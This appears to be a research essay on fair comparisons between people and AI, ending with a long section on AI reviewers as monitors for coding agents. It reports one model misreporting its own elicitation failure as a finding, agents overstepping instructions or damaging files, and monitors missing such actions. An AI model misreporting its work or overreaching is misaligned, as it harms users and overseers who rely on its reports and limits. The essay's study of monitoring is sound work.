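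Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judges AI models by the standard it expects of its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short article, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders scored the work against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could leave the task to the AI.

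The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. In a small experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It didn't recognize that its own poor elicitation had caused these failures, and it reported them as an important finding about the models.

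Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so whether AI had reached "human level" on that task depended on which kind of worker Epoch used as the baseline.

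Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark rankings don't match these results. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, developers sometimes train their models to do well on them, and most contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's tasks require models to gather context and use judgment, and the models did worse on the open-ended ones.

Even a benchmark with realistic tasks and professional baselines may be a poor guide to AI's economic effects. OpenAI's GDPval covers work from many occupations, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Matching an expert on a self-contained assignment is easier than producing work that a particular employer will accept without changes.

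Epoch's standard also has weaknesses. It is a list of requirements rather than a measured human score, and an employee's first draft might not reach 100% either. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes models more likely to fail all the remaining ones. The results are good evidence that AI can't yet replace Epoch's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much of their work it can take over.

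### Educated adults or everyone alive?

METR, Microsoft and Epoch all used professionals as their baseline, and ForecastBench similarly uses superforecasters. Two proposals from 2026 instead try to define "human level" in general.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The tasks would cover ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, researchers would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms.

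They require some schooling because many real-world tasks depend on knowledge and skills people gain through education. A system would probably struggle with some of
 those real-world tasks if it fell below the human median on even one faculty. One that scored above the median on all ten would, in their words, match "at least 50% of the human sample".

Most of the people in the sample would fail that standard themselves. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half.

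Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with the whole world's population. They give each test question a difficulty level based on the share p of all people who could answer it:

L = −log_B(p)

B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. They annotate questions for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and estimate B separately for each. This puts different benchmarks on the same scale, which could eventually include benchmarks that no human has taken.

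No one has tested a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues start from existing tests, such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They give a language model the question, a description of the test takers and the share who got it right, and ask it to estimate what share of everyone alive would get it right. The choice of population can change a level considerably. With B = 10, a problem that half of the students can solve has a level of 0.3 for them, but a level of 0.7 for the world's population if only a fifth of people could solve it.

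With this method, the human baseline would consist partly of an AI model's predictions about humans. Romero and colleagues checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version had small errors. But that check covered only people who took these exams. The method has to work for adults who never finished school or never took a standardized test, and the evidence is weakest for them.

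DeepMind's proposal is suited to testing whether an AI has the full range of abilities typical of an educated adult. The world scale shows how rare an AI's level of ability is among all people, and whether the AI is further ahead in some areas than in others. Romero and colleagues find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. A hospital couldn't use either comparison to decide whether to rely on an AI diagnosis. Few people in either reference group could diagnose a rare blood disease, so an AI could outperform nearly all of them and still be worse than a hematologist.

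## What counts as a fair comparison?

The right human baseline depends on the decision somebody has to make, and so do the right test conditions. Three standards cover most cases:

- In a matched comparison, both sides get the same information, time and tools. It shows who combines the same evidence better.
- In a best-effort comparison, each side gets the best conditions its advocates can devise. It shows who could do better.
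- In an as-deployed comparison, each side works under the conditions it would face in the actual job. It shows who will do better there.

Suppose an insurer has 4,000 old claims, 400 of which turned out to be fraudulent. The company's claims reviewers and an AI model each estimate the chance of fraud for every claim. Investigators have time for only 400 claims, so each side's score is the percentage of fraudulent claims among the 400 it rated most likely to be fraudulent. Picking claims at random would score about 10%. These numbers are invented.

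| Standard | Reviewers' conditions | Model's conditions | Reviewers | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | The written file, ten minutes, no tools | The same | 52% | 58% |
| Best-effort | 45 minutes, phone calls, a second opinion | Tested prompts, a fraud database, several attempts | 74% | 67% |
| As-deployed | Three minutes, late in a long shift | One short prompt, poorly scanned files | 41% | 55% |

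The model makes better use of the written file. Reviewers do better than the model when they have time to phone a garage about a repair, but they don't have that time in the job as it stands, so the model does better there too. An insurer that has to choose between the two next month needs the last row. The second row is more useful to an insurer thinking of hiring more reviewers to give each one more time.

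People often misread what a result compares. Microsoft didn't let doctors use books because it was measuring what they can do unaided, but "four times as accurate" sounds like a claim about how doctors perform in hospitals. Meehl's two conditions describe a matched comparison, so the record of formulas against human judges is strongest as evidence about how well each combines the same data.

### Should both sides get identical conditions?

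Identical conditions are easy to check, and nobody has to judge how much help each side deserves. They can also correct false assumptions about people. Critics had faulted language models for doing well on a reasoning task even when the instructions were irrelevant, which suggested that the models weren't really reading them. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) reports that people given the same irrelevant instructions also did surprisingly well.

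Giving both sides the same questions can still leave one worse off. The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen argued that some studies had underrated language models by testing them without the practice that people received. A person who has done a few practice trials knows what kind of answer the researchers want, but a model given only the question lacks that information. Ying and colleagues cite Lampinen's 2024 work to show how carefully researchers need to match conditions. The remedy here is to match them more closely, for example by putting the practice trials in the model's prompt.

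Other handicaps remain even when the conditions are identical. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows an idea from research on children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that requires speech would miss what they understand. Speaking is a side demand, meaning a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Turning a sum into a story also adds a side demand, but using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

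Hu and Frank tested 13 language models on four kinds of task, each in a version with low side demands and one with high side demands. For example, they tested how well a model predicts the last word of a passage either by measuring the probability it gave to the right word or by asking it in a prompt which word was most likely to come next. Models generally did worse on the high-demand versions, and smaller models' scores dropped more than larger models' did. This difference was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, though only just for grammar.

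The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and today's leading models are unlikely to have trouble with such simple prompts. But the finding shows why identical conditions don't guarantee equal elicitation gaps. The same demand can lower one side's performance much more than the other's, and then the gaps don't cancel out. For example, if the insurer gives both sides ten minutes with a 300-page file, reading speed will limit only the reviewer.

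Identical conditions also can't equalize what each side brings to the test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a driver who, when looking out for pedestrians, can't help using street signs to predict where people will cross, while an algorithm trained only to spot pedestrians lacks that knowledge. Researchers who study animals have long faced this problem, and *Thinking Animals*, a book review, warns that giving several species the same task doesn't mean giving them the same test.

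Tailored conditions solve these problems but can lead to uneven effort. A team of AI engineers may spend six weeks on prompts and an afternoon on the instructions for people, without meaning to favour either side, because they know better how to improve prompts. A hospital designing a study may do the opposite.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says in its guidance on comparing models that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. The same approach works for comparing people with AI, provided that somebody keeps track of the effort spent on each side.

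### Where does elicitation end?

If a judge gets enough help, the comparison no longer tests the same judge. AISI defines elicitation broadly enough to include groups of copies of a model that criticize each other. That suits an institute that wants to know what an attacker could achieve with a model. Greenblatt and colleagues use a narrower definition, which rules out including a dictionary in the prompt for a translation test.

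One way to decide whether help is fair is to ask whether it supplies knowledge or skill that the judge lacked. Feedback, fine-tuning and tools can each do so in some cases and not in others.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, feedback made people predict violence less often. They already knew how rare violence was, so the improvement from predicting it less often looks like elicitation. If the feedback had taught them which past offences predict violence, it would have been training. Researchers could try to separate elicitation from training by replacing the feedback with one sentence of advice, such as "Most people predict violence far too often." Any improvement from that advice can't come from learning which defendants are dangerous.

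Testing a fine-tuned model on a subject that the training examples didn't cover is a better way to tell whether the training taught it something new than going by the amount of data. An improvement on that subject is more likely to come from ability the model already had. Turtel and colleagues used thousands of questions, easily enough to teach their forecasting model something, but the training mostly just corrected its percentages.

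Tools are the hardest case. A calculator prevents slips in arithmetic, but a fraud database contains facts that a reviewer couldn't know, so in a matched comparison either both sides should have the database or neither should. Leli and Filskov gave their clinicians the other side's answer. That answer shouldn't count as a tool in a contest between the two sides, because the test then measures them together.

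An as-deployed comparison mostly avoids the question of what preparation to allow. If the insurer plans to train its reviewers for a month and fine-tune the model on past claims, the test should include both, whatever they are called. For a best-effort comparison, the simplest solution is to allow any preparation that doesn't use the test cases or the other side's answers, and to count the time and money it takes.

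### A working procedure

No procedure can guarantee a fair result, but the following steps would prevent many of the problems in the studies described so far.

1. State the decision at stake. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation advises testers to establish first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If no result would change the insurer's plans, it can save its money.
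2. Choose the standard and write it down before testing. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever row of the table looks best afterwards.
3. Set a budget for each side. Equal effort could mean 100 hours spent on improving each side's conditions. Equal cost could mean the same amount per claim. The two can give very different results. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, three minutes cost $2, and suppose that the best-effort model also costs $2 per claim. At that price the model wins by 67% to 41%, but the reviewers' 74% costs $30 per claim.
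4. Raise the effort on each side until its score levels off. Preparation should use separate claims, and NAAIMES also wants a record of every setting that testers tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the final set-up was fair.
5. Let advocates of each side review the set-up before anyone sees the results. Good Judgment objected to the conditions on ForecastBench after AI systems had drawn level, when the objections were easy to dismiss as self-interested. Advocates may ask for endless changes, so the review needs a deadline.
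6. Report score against cost. In the best-effort test, the reviewers cost $28 more per claim than the model, or $112,000 for all 4,000 claims. They caught 296 of the fraudulent claims and the model caught 268. Each of the 28 extra catches therefore cost $4,000, which is worth paying only if catching a fraudulent claim saves more than that on average.
7. Work out how large an undetected elicitation gap would have to be to overturn the verdict.

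The fourth step can fail because some scores never seem to level off. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the performance of seven models on simulated cyberattacks kept rising as they used more computation, without levelling off. On one simulation that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In such cases, testers should stop at the largest budget that anyone facing the decision would pay, and publish the scores at every budget tested. The same applies when testing people, whose scores may still be rising when the money runs out.

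### How large a hidden gap would overturn the verdict?

In the best-effort test, the reviewers lead by 7 points. The bias identity implies that the model is really the better judge if

model's undetected gap − reviewers' undetected gap > 7 points

The insurer can't observe these gaps, but it can ask what would produce one that large. One possibility is that the model would score higher if the insurer spent more on it. Suppose the model scored 60% at 25 cents per claim, 64% at 50 cents, 66% at $1 and 67% at $2. Each doubling added half as much as the one before (4 points, then 2, then 1). If that pattern continues, all further doublings would add a total of 1 point (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …).

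A technical fault is another possibility. Suppose some files reached the model with pages missing, and it catches only 20% of the fraudulent claims in those files. For its true score to be 74%, the share u of fraudulent claims with missing pages would have to satisfy

74 − (74 − 20)u = 67, so u = 7/54, or about 13%

A clerk can check this by looking through 100 randomly chosen fraudulent claims. If none has missing pages, the insurer can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 3% of fraudulent claims. At 3%, it would hide only about 1.5 points.

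Together, the extra spending and the largest plausible fault would reduce the reviewers' lead from 7 points to 4.5. The lead is also subject to chance. If the reviewers caught 68 fraudulent claims that the model missed, and the model caught 40 that the reviewers missed, the standard error of the difference is √(68 + 40 − 28²/400), or about 10.3 claims. That gives a 95% interval for the lead of roughly 2 to 12 points. If the true lead were at the bottom of that range and the model also had the full 2.5-point gap, the model would be half a point ahead. But several unlikely things would have to be true at once, and correcting any undetected gap on the reviewers' side would increase their lead. The reviewers therefore probably could do better than the model, though the insurer shouldn't treat this as settled.

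The calculation covers only the problems that someone thought of. A different scaffold added 35.9 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and the insurer's figures don't rule out a similar gain. The insurer could give a second team a month to improve the model's set-up. If that team gains only a point or two, a hidden gap of 7 points becomes harder to believe.

### What a report should disclose

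Readers can do such calculations for themselves only if they know how each side was tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, and several apply to any comparison between people and AI:

- For the model, a report should give the exact version, the safeguards that were active, the prompts, tools and scaffold, and the limits on computation. It should also include results under other conditions, or state that nobody tested any.
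- For people, it should give their number, qualifications and recruitment, how much time they had and what resources they could use. Full marks also require their incentives and the time they actually spent.
- It should disclose any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly elicited human sample sets the baseline too low, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. They also want developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. Developers could do this by stating how large a gap would overturn the verdict.

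STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could describe a bad test in perfect detail and still score well. But poor reporting can hide a great deal. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of elicitation for any test, and none specified what would disprove its conclusions.

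OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's version asked for one correct answer from a list. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had apparently hidden o3's progress.

Google's report gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added some from other publications. Against those scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so the human baseline was too low for that comparison. Reed and colleagues point this out, as STREAM requires.

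All three raters also helped write STREAM, and some of their ratings required judgment. They sent their assessments to the developers and invited objections before finalizing them. The reports date from spring 2025, and developers may disclose more now.

### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers object to any contest between humans and AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that benchmarks influence what developers build. If the goal is to beat a person working alone, they say, developers will build replacements for people and neglect the skills of a good colleague, such as asking useful questions and admitting uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI system more accurate can make a human–AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong.

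The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. The score Y depends on the computation K and the minutes of human time L:

Y = f(K, L)

Researchers would report the scores for people alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the two together, as well as how much each extra minute of human time adds.

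Testing humans and AI together can reveal options that a study comparing them only as rivals would miss. Suppose the insurer's model screens all 4,000 claims for $2 each, and reviewers spend 45 minutes, at a cost of $30, on each of the 800 claims where the model is least certain. The average cost is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = $8 per claim. If the model and reviewers together catch 76% of the fraudulent claims, they catch more than the reviewers alone at about a quarter of the cost.

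A team of people and AI isn't always better than its stronger member, as Goh and colleagues' first trial of doctors with GPT-4 showed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. They cite a study in which people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence better than either did alone, and a review that found an AI teammate often makes coordination, communication and trust worse.

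Joint tests don't remove the elicitation problem either, because a team has its own elicitation gap, which depends on the interface, the division of work and how well people have learned to use the system. The doctors in Goh's trial, for example, might have scored much higher with training in how to use GPT-4. Researchers who want all three of Stanford's scores need to elicit people, AI and the team well.

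The most practical objection to joint testing is the money and time it takes to recruit people. Developers may have replaced the model before the study is finished. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three tiers: cheap tests of the AI alone, then tests in which another AI model stands in for the human user, and then tests with real people for systems close to release. They accept that the stand-ins probably show too little of people's biases, tiredness and variety, so the middle tier may miss the problems that joint testing is meant to find. Stanford was still preparing its own centaur evaluations when it published its proposal.

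The argument about what developers should build is also separate from what a buyer needs to know. If the insurer wants to run the model overnight with nobody at work, it needs the model's score without a reviewer. Kulveit and colleagues agree that such tests should continue. They give the example of self-driving cars, which must be safe on their own but also have to share the road with human drivers.

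## Can such studies show that AI may replace human oversight?

Companies that let AI models write code or run commands often keep a person in the process to catch the model's mistakes. This human oversight consists of four tasks, and comparing people's accuracy with an AI reviewer's covers only part of them:

| Task | Example | What an accuracy comparison measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking outputs | Reading code that a model wrote | The share of errors each reviewer finds, and false alarms if the researchers count them |
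| Approving actions | Allowing or refusing a command before it runs | The share of dangerous commands each reviewer stops, again with or without false alarms |
| Overriding decisions | Reversing a model's rejection of a loan application | Who is right when they disagree, but not whether the person would dare to act |
| Answering for results | Explaining a mistake to a customer or a court | Nothing |

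If an AI reviewer outscores people at checking, a company has a reason to let it do the checking. The company still has to decide who can stop the system and who is responsible for any damage.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Suppose a bank's staff would catch 80% of an AI system's serious mistakes if they had enough time and training, while an AI reviewer would catch 70%. A study tests untrained staff at the end of a long shift, and they catch 50%. This poor elicitation makes replacement look safe before it is, so the bank replaces them. The AI reviewer then misses 30% of the serious mistakes, when staff with enough time and training would have missed 20%.

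Now suppose the AI reviewer would catch 90% of serious mistakes with a good prompt and the complete files, but the study gives it one line of instructions and it catches 60%. The bank therefore keeps its staff, who catch 80% at best, and at least twice as many serious mistakes get through as would with the properly prompted AI. Keeping a person in charge leaves the worse check in place in this case, even though it feels like the cautious choice.

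A poorly elicited AI reviewer also gives a misleading picture of the system under review, because both often run on the same model. A model that can find a subtle security flaw in a program can probably help someone exploit that flaw. A bank that underrates the model as a reviewer may therefore also underrate the damage an agent built on it could do.

### Labelling text

Labelling is a simple form of checking. Researchers pay people to sort texts into categories or to rate the answers of AI models, and many now use a model instead. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an influential early study, compared how well ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sorted 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by whether a tweet was about content moderation. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost about a thirtieth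 as much.

The workers had good records on the site and got the same written instructions as ChatGPT, but no training. The answer key came from three political science students whom the researchers had trained. "Accuracy" therefore meant agreement with the students, so ChatGPT couldn't have beaten them even if its labels were better. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT could replace untrained online workers on these tasks, but it couldn't have shown that ChatGPT could replace the students. Two runs of ChatGPT did agree with each other more often (91% to 97%) than two students did (79%), but that doesn't show that ChatGPT's labels were more often correct.

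Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that needs no answer key:

1. Leave out one of at least three human labellers.
2. For each item, compare how well the model and the left-out person agree with the remaining people.
3. Work out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person (ρᶠ) and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρʰ). Ties count for both.
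4. The model beats this person if ρᶠ is significantly larger than ρʰ − ε.
5. Repeat this for every labeller. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most. Suppose an expert does at least as well as the model on 90% of the items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 75%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model can still win the comparison, given enough items. That may be sensible for a research budget, but it is generous for oversight, where experts are likely to do the most important checking.

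On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. The prompt could decide the outcome. When the task was to rate summaries, GPT-4o-mini beat none of the experts with a plain prompt, but with four worked examples it beat 77% of them on average. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, found a similar effect with 18 newer models and a revised test. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. (Some of the extra passes may be luck, since a model with five prompts has five chances.)

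The revised test replaces one member of a panel of human labellers with the model and checks whether the panel's agreement falls by more than a set margin. At the standard panel size, the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the people)

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If well-instructed people reach 0.8, the model may lower the agreement by 0.02. If hurried people reach only 0.4, it may lower it by 0.06. Poor elicitation of the people thus makes the test more lenient, and it also lowers the standard of the typical labeller whom the model has to match. But it can work against the model too. Calderon and colleagues warn that when labellers are inconsistent, it becomes hard to show that the model is as good as they are.

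Neither test can detect a mistake that all the labellers share, so a model that repeats the mistake will look like a better replacement than one that avoids it.

### Finding errors in code

Code review is closer to what overseers of AI systems do, and some studies have elicited people's reviews fairly well. OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared it with paid contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. The choice of bugs favoured people, because the contractors who planted them were supposed to use only bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries.

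McAleese and colleagues note that these contractors' work isn't the best humans can do. They think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library. The short reviews may be an elicitation gap, which clearer instructions or better pay might close. The missing knowledge is a real weakness of these contractors, but a company could hire people who have it. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

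Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects and tested whether AI reviewers could find them in the code changes that had introduced them. Claude Opus 5 named 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Yang and colleagues put the human reviewers' score at 50%, but that figure is easy to misread.

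That 50% follows from how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark. They took half of the bugs from comments in which human reviewers had pointed them out, and the other half were bugs that reviewers had missed and that came to light later. If the benchmark had included 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, the human score would have been 80%. They found roughly equal numbers of both kinds while collecting them, but those numbers also depend on how they sampled and filtered the projects' records.

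The separate results are more informative. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, and missed 20.4% of those they had caught. The first result is strong evidence that adding an AI reviewer would help these projects, and the second suggests that removing the human reviewers would let some bugs through. But these results can't show whether humans or the AI find more bugs overall, and the benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody has noticed.

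The human reviews in this study were ordinary reviews that nobody had elicited, done under whatever time pressure each project had. The AI reviews, by contrast, depended on choices the researchers made. Raising the reasoning effort of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from low to maximum increased its score from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. A prompt that encouraged models to explore the code more thoroughly improved results by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, three Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer plausible but wrong code changes at high effort than at low effort.

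Tests on public projects may also overstate how well the AI reviewers perform. On the private code of one large company, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. The score counts only the bugs a reviewer finds, so apart from the five-comment limit, it hardly penalizes false alarms.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before a risky step, unless the user had changed the settings. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started by default in "auto mode", in which a second AI model decides whether to allow such steps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, which Anthropic ran before the change. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, and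 at some point one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A company that ran a command only if both auto mode and the testers approved it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

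The testers knew they were in a study, but not that it measured how they handled permission prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so a bad command put nothing of theirs at risk. Most of the prompts they saw were harmless, and their attention faded. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but the people in the comparison had little reason to look closely.

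Anthropic's post doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this experiment. That matters because a reviewer could have scored 100% by refusing everything. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports error rates for the version of auto mode it describes. That version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, so it wasn't refusing everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The same post calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems.

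Anthropic was testing its own product, and its field data are weaker evidence than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group judged each action themselves, one relied on an AI reviewer, and one set standing rules in advance. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged each action, and 14.5 points less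 than the AI reviewer. The people who judged each action therefore blocked about 6 points more overreach than the AI reviewer, though a difference that small could be chance.

Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw dozens of prompts, only one of them dangerous. People find it easier to stay alert when there is often something to find. The studies also used different AI reviewers and types of action, so their results don't contradict each other, but a figure like "people catch 13.6%" means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

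### Should tired and hurried people be the benchmark?

Anthropic could reply that its testers behaved much like real users, who approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers other evidence of poor conditions. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched off the prompts, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds per session.

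Code reviewers are under pressure too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which drew on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, found that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden on reviewers. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the code changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while commenting 22% less often. The agents may have improved over those seven months, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the size of the changes stayed about the same, and people in these projects meanwhile became less willing to approve code written by humans.

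If people really review AI under these conditions, an as-deployed comparison should use them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) takes this argument furthest, holding that agents should replace human inspection, partly because they apply the same scrutiny at 3 a.m. on a Sunday as on a Monday morning.

The reply is that companies have a third option, improving the conditions, which Anthropic's experiment didn't test. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested something like it in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests from an agent to judge. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. For example, a request might look harmless by itself but send out a file that the agent had earlier filled with confidential data.

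| Approval screen | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

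Better information cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%. Most of the reduction came from showing people more facts. The advantage of the last screen over the log might be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues describe the whole analysis as exploratory. Nobody has shown that the better screen would work as well when only one request in fifty is unsafe. But the first screen resembles what many users see today, so testing people with it alone would have made their judgment look much worse than it is when they have better information.

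Better conditions take more time. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day take 55 minutes, which few programmers would accept. If an AI reviewer cleared 95 of them, the remaining 5 would take under 3 minutes, and a larger share of the prompts the person saw would be suspicious. This arrangement might give people the conditions they need, though they would never see the dangerous commands that the AI reviewer wrongly cleared. Some changes also backfire, such as Yan's standing rules, which were meant to give users more control. People mostly set the rule to "ask me" and then approved the overreach when asked.

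In other cases, people could do what the AI does but aren't given the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* collected the views of 45 scientists on reviews of research papers. One said that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code in which the AI reviewer had found a potentially fatal error. A journal could pay someone to open it, but a test of unpaid reviewers with a few hours to spare can't show whether that would be worth the money.

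Human performance under poor conditions is the right benchmark for a company that has to choose between today's reviewers and an AI reviewer next week, but not for a regulator writing rules for the next ten years or for anyone who claims that people can't do the job.

### What an average leaves out

Even a well-elicited comparison can point to the wrong reviewer if it counts all errors equally. Take 1,000 harmful actions, of which 990 would cost $1,000 each and 10 would cost $1 million each. Suppose an AI reviewer stops 90% of the cheap ones and 4 of the expensive ones, while a person stops 60% of the cheap ones and 8 of the expensive ones. The AI reviewer stops 89.5% of all the harmful actions and the person 60.2%. Yet the damage that gets through is

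AI reviewer: 99 × $1,000 + 6 × $1,000,000 ≈ $6.1 million

person: 396 × $1,000 + 2 × $1,000,000 ≈ $2.4 million

A test with 100 randomly chosen actions would include about one of the expensive ones, so it couldn't reveal the problem. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, a person's rare interventions could be worth more than their effect on the average suggests.

The numbers are invented, and the real pattern could be the reverse. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were less likely than AI reviewers to catch severe bugs and more likely to catch problems that make code hard to maintain. The benchmark's design may partly explain the result for severe bugs too, because users are more likely to report a severe bug that got past the reviewers than a minor one. Researchers studying severe cases need to deliberately test many of them and report the results separately.

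An average also hides errors that the AI reviewer shares with the AI system it reviews. The chance that a harmful action gets through is

P(agent attempts it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent attempted it)

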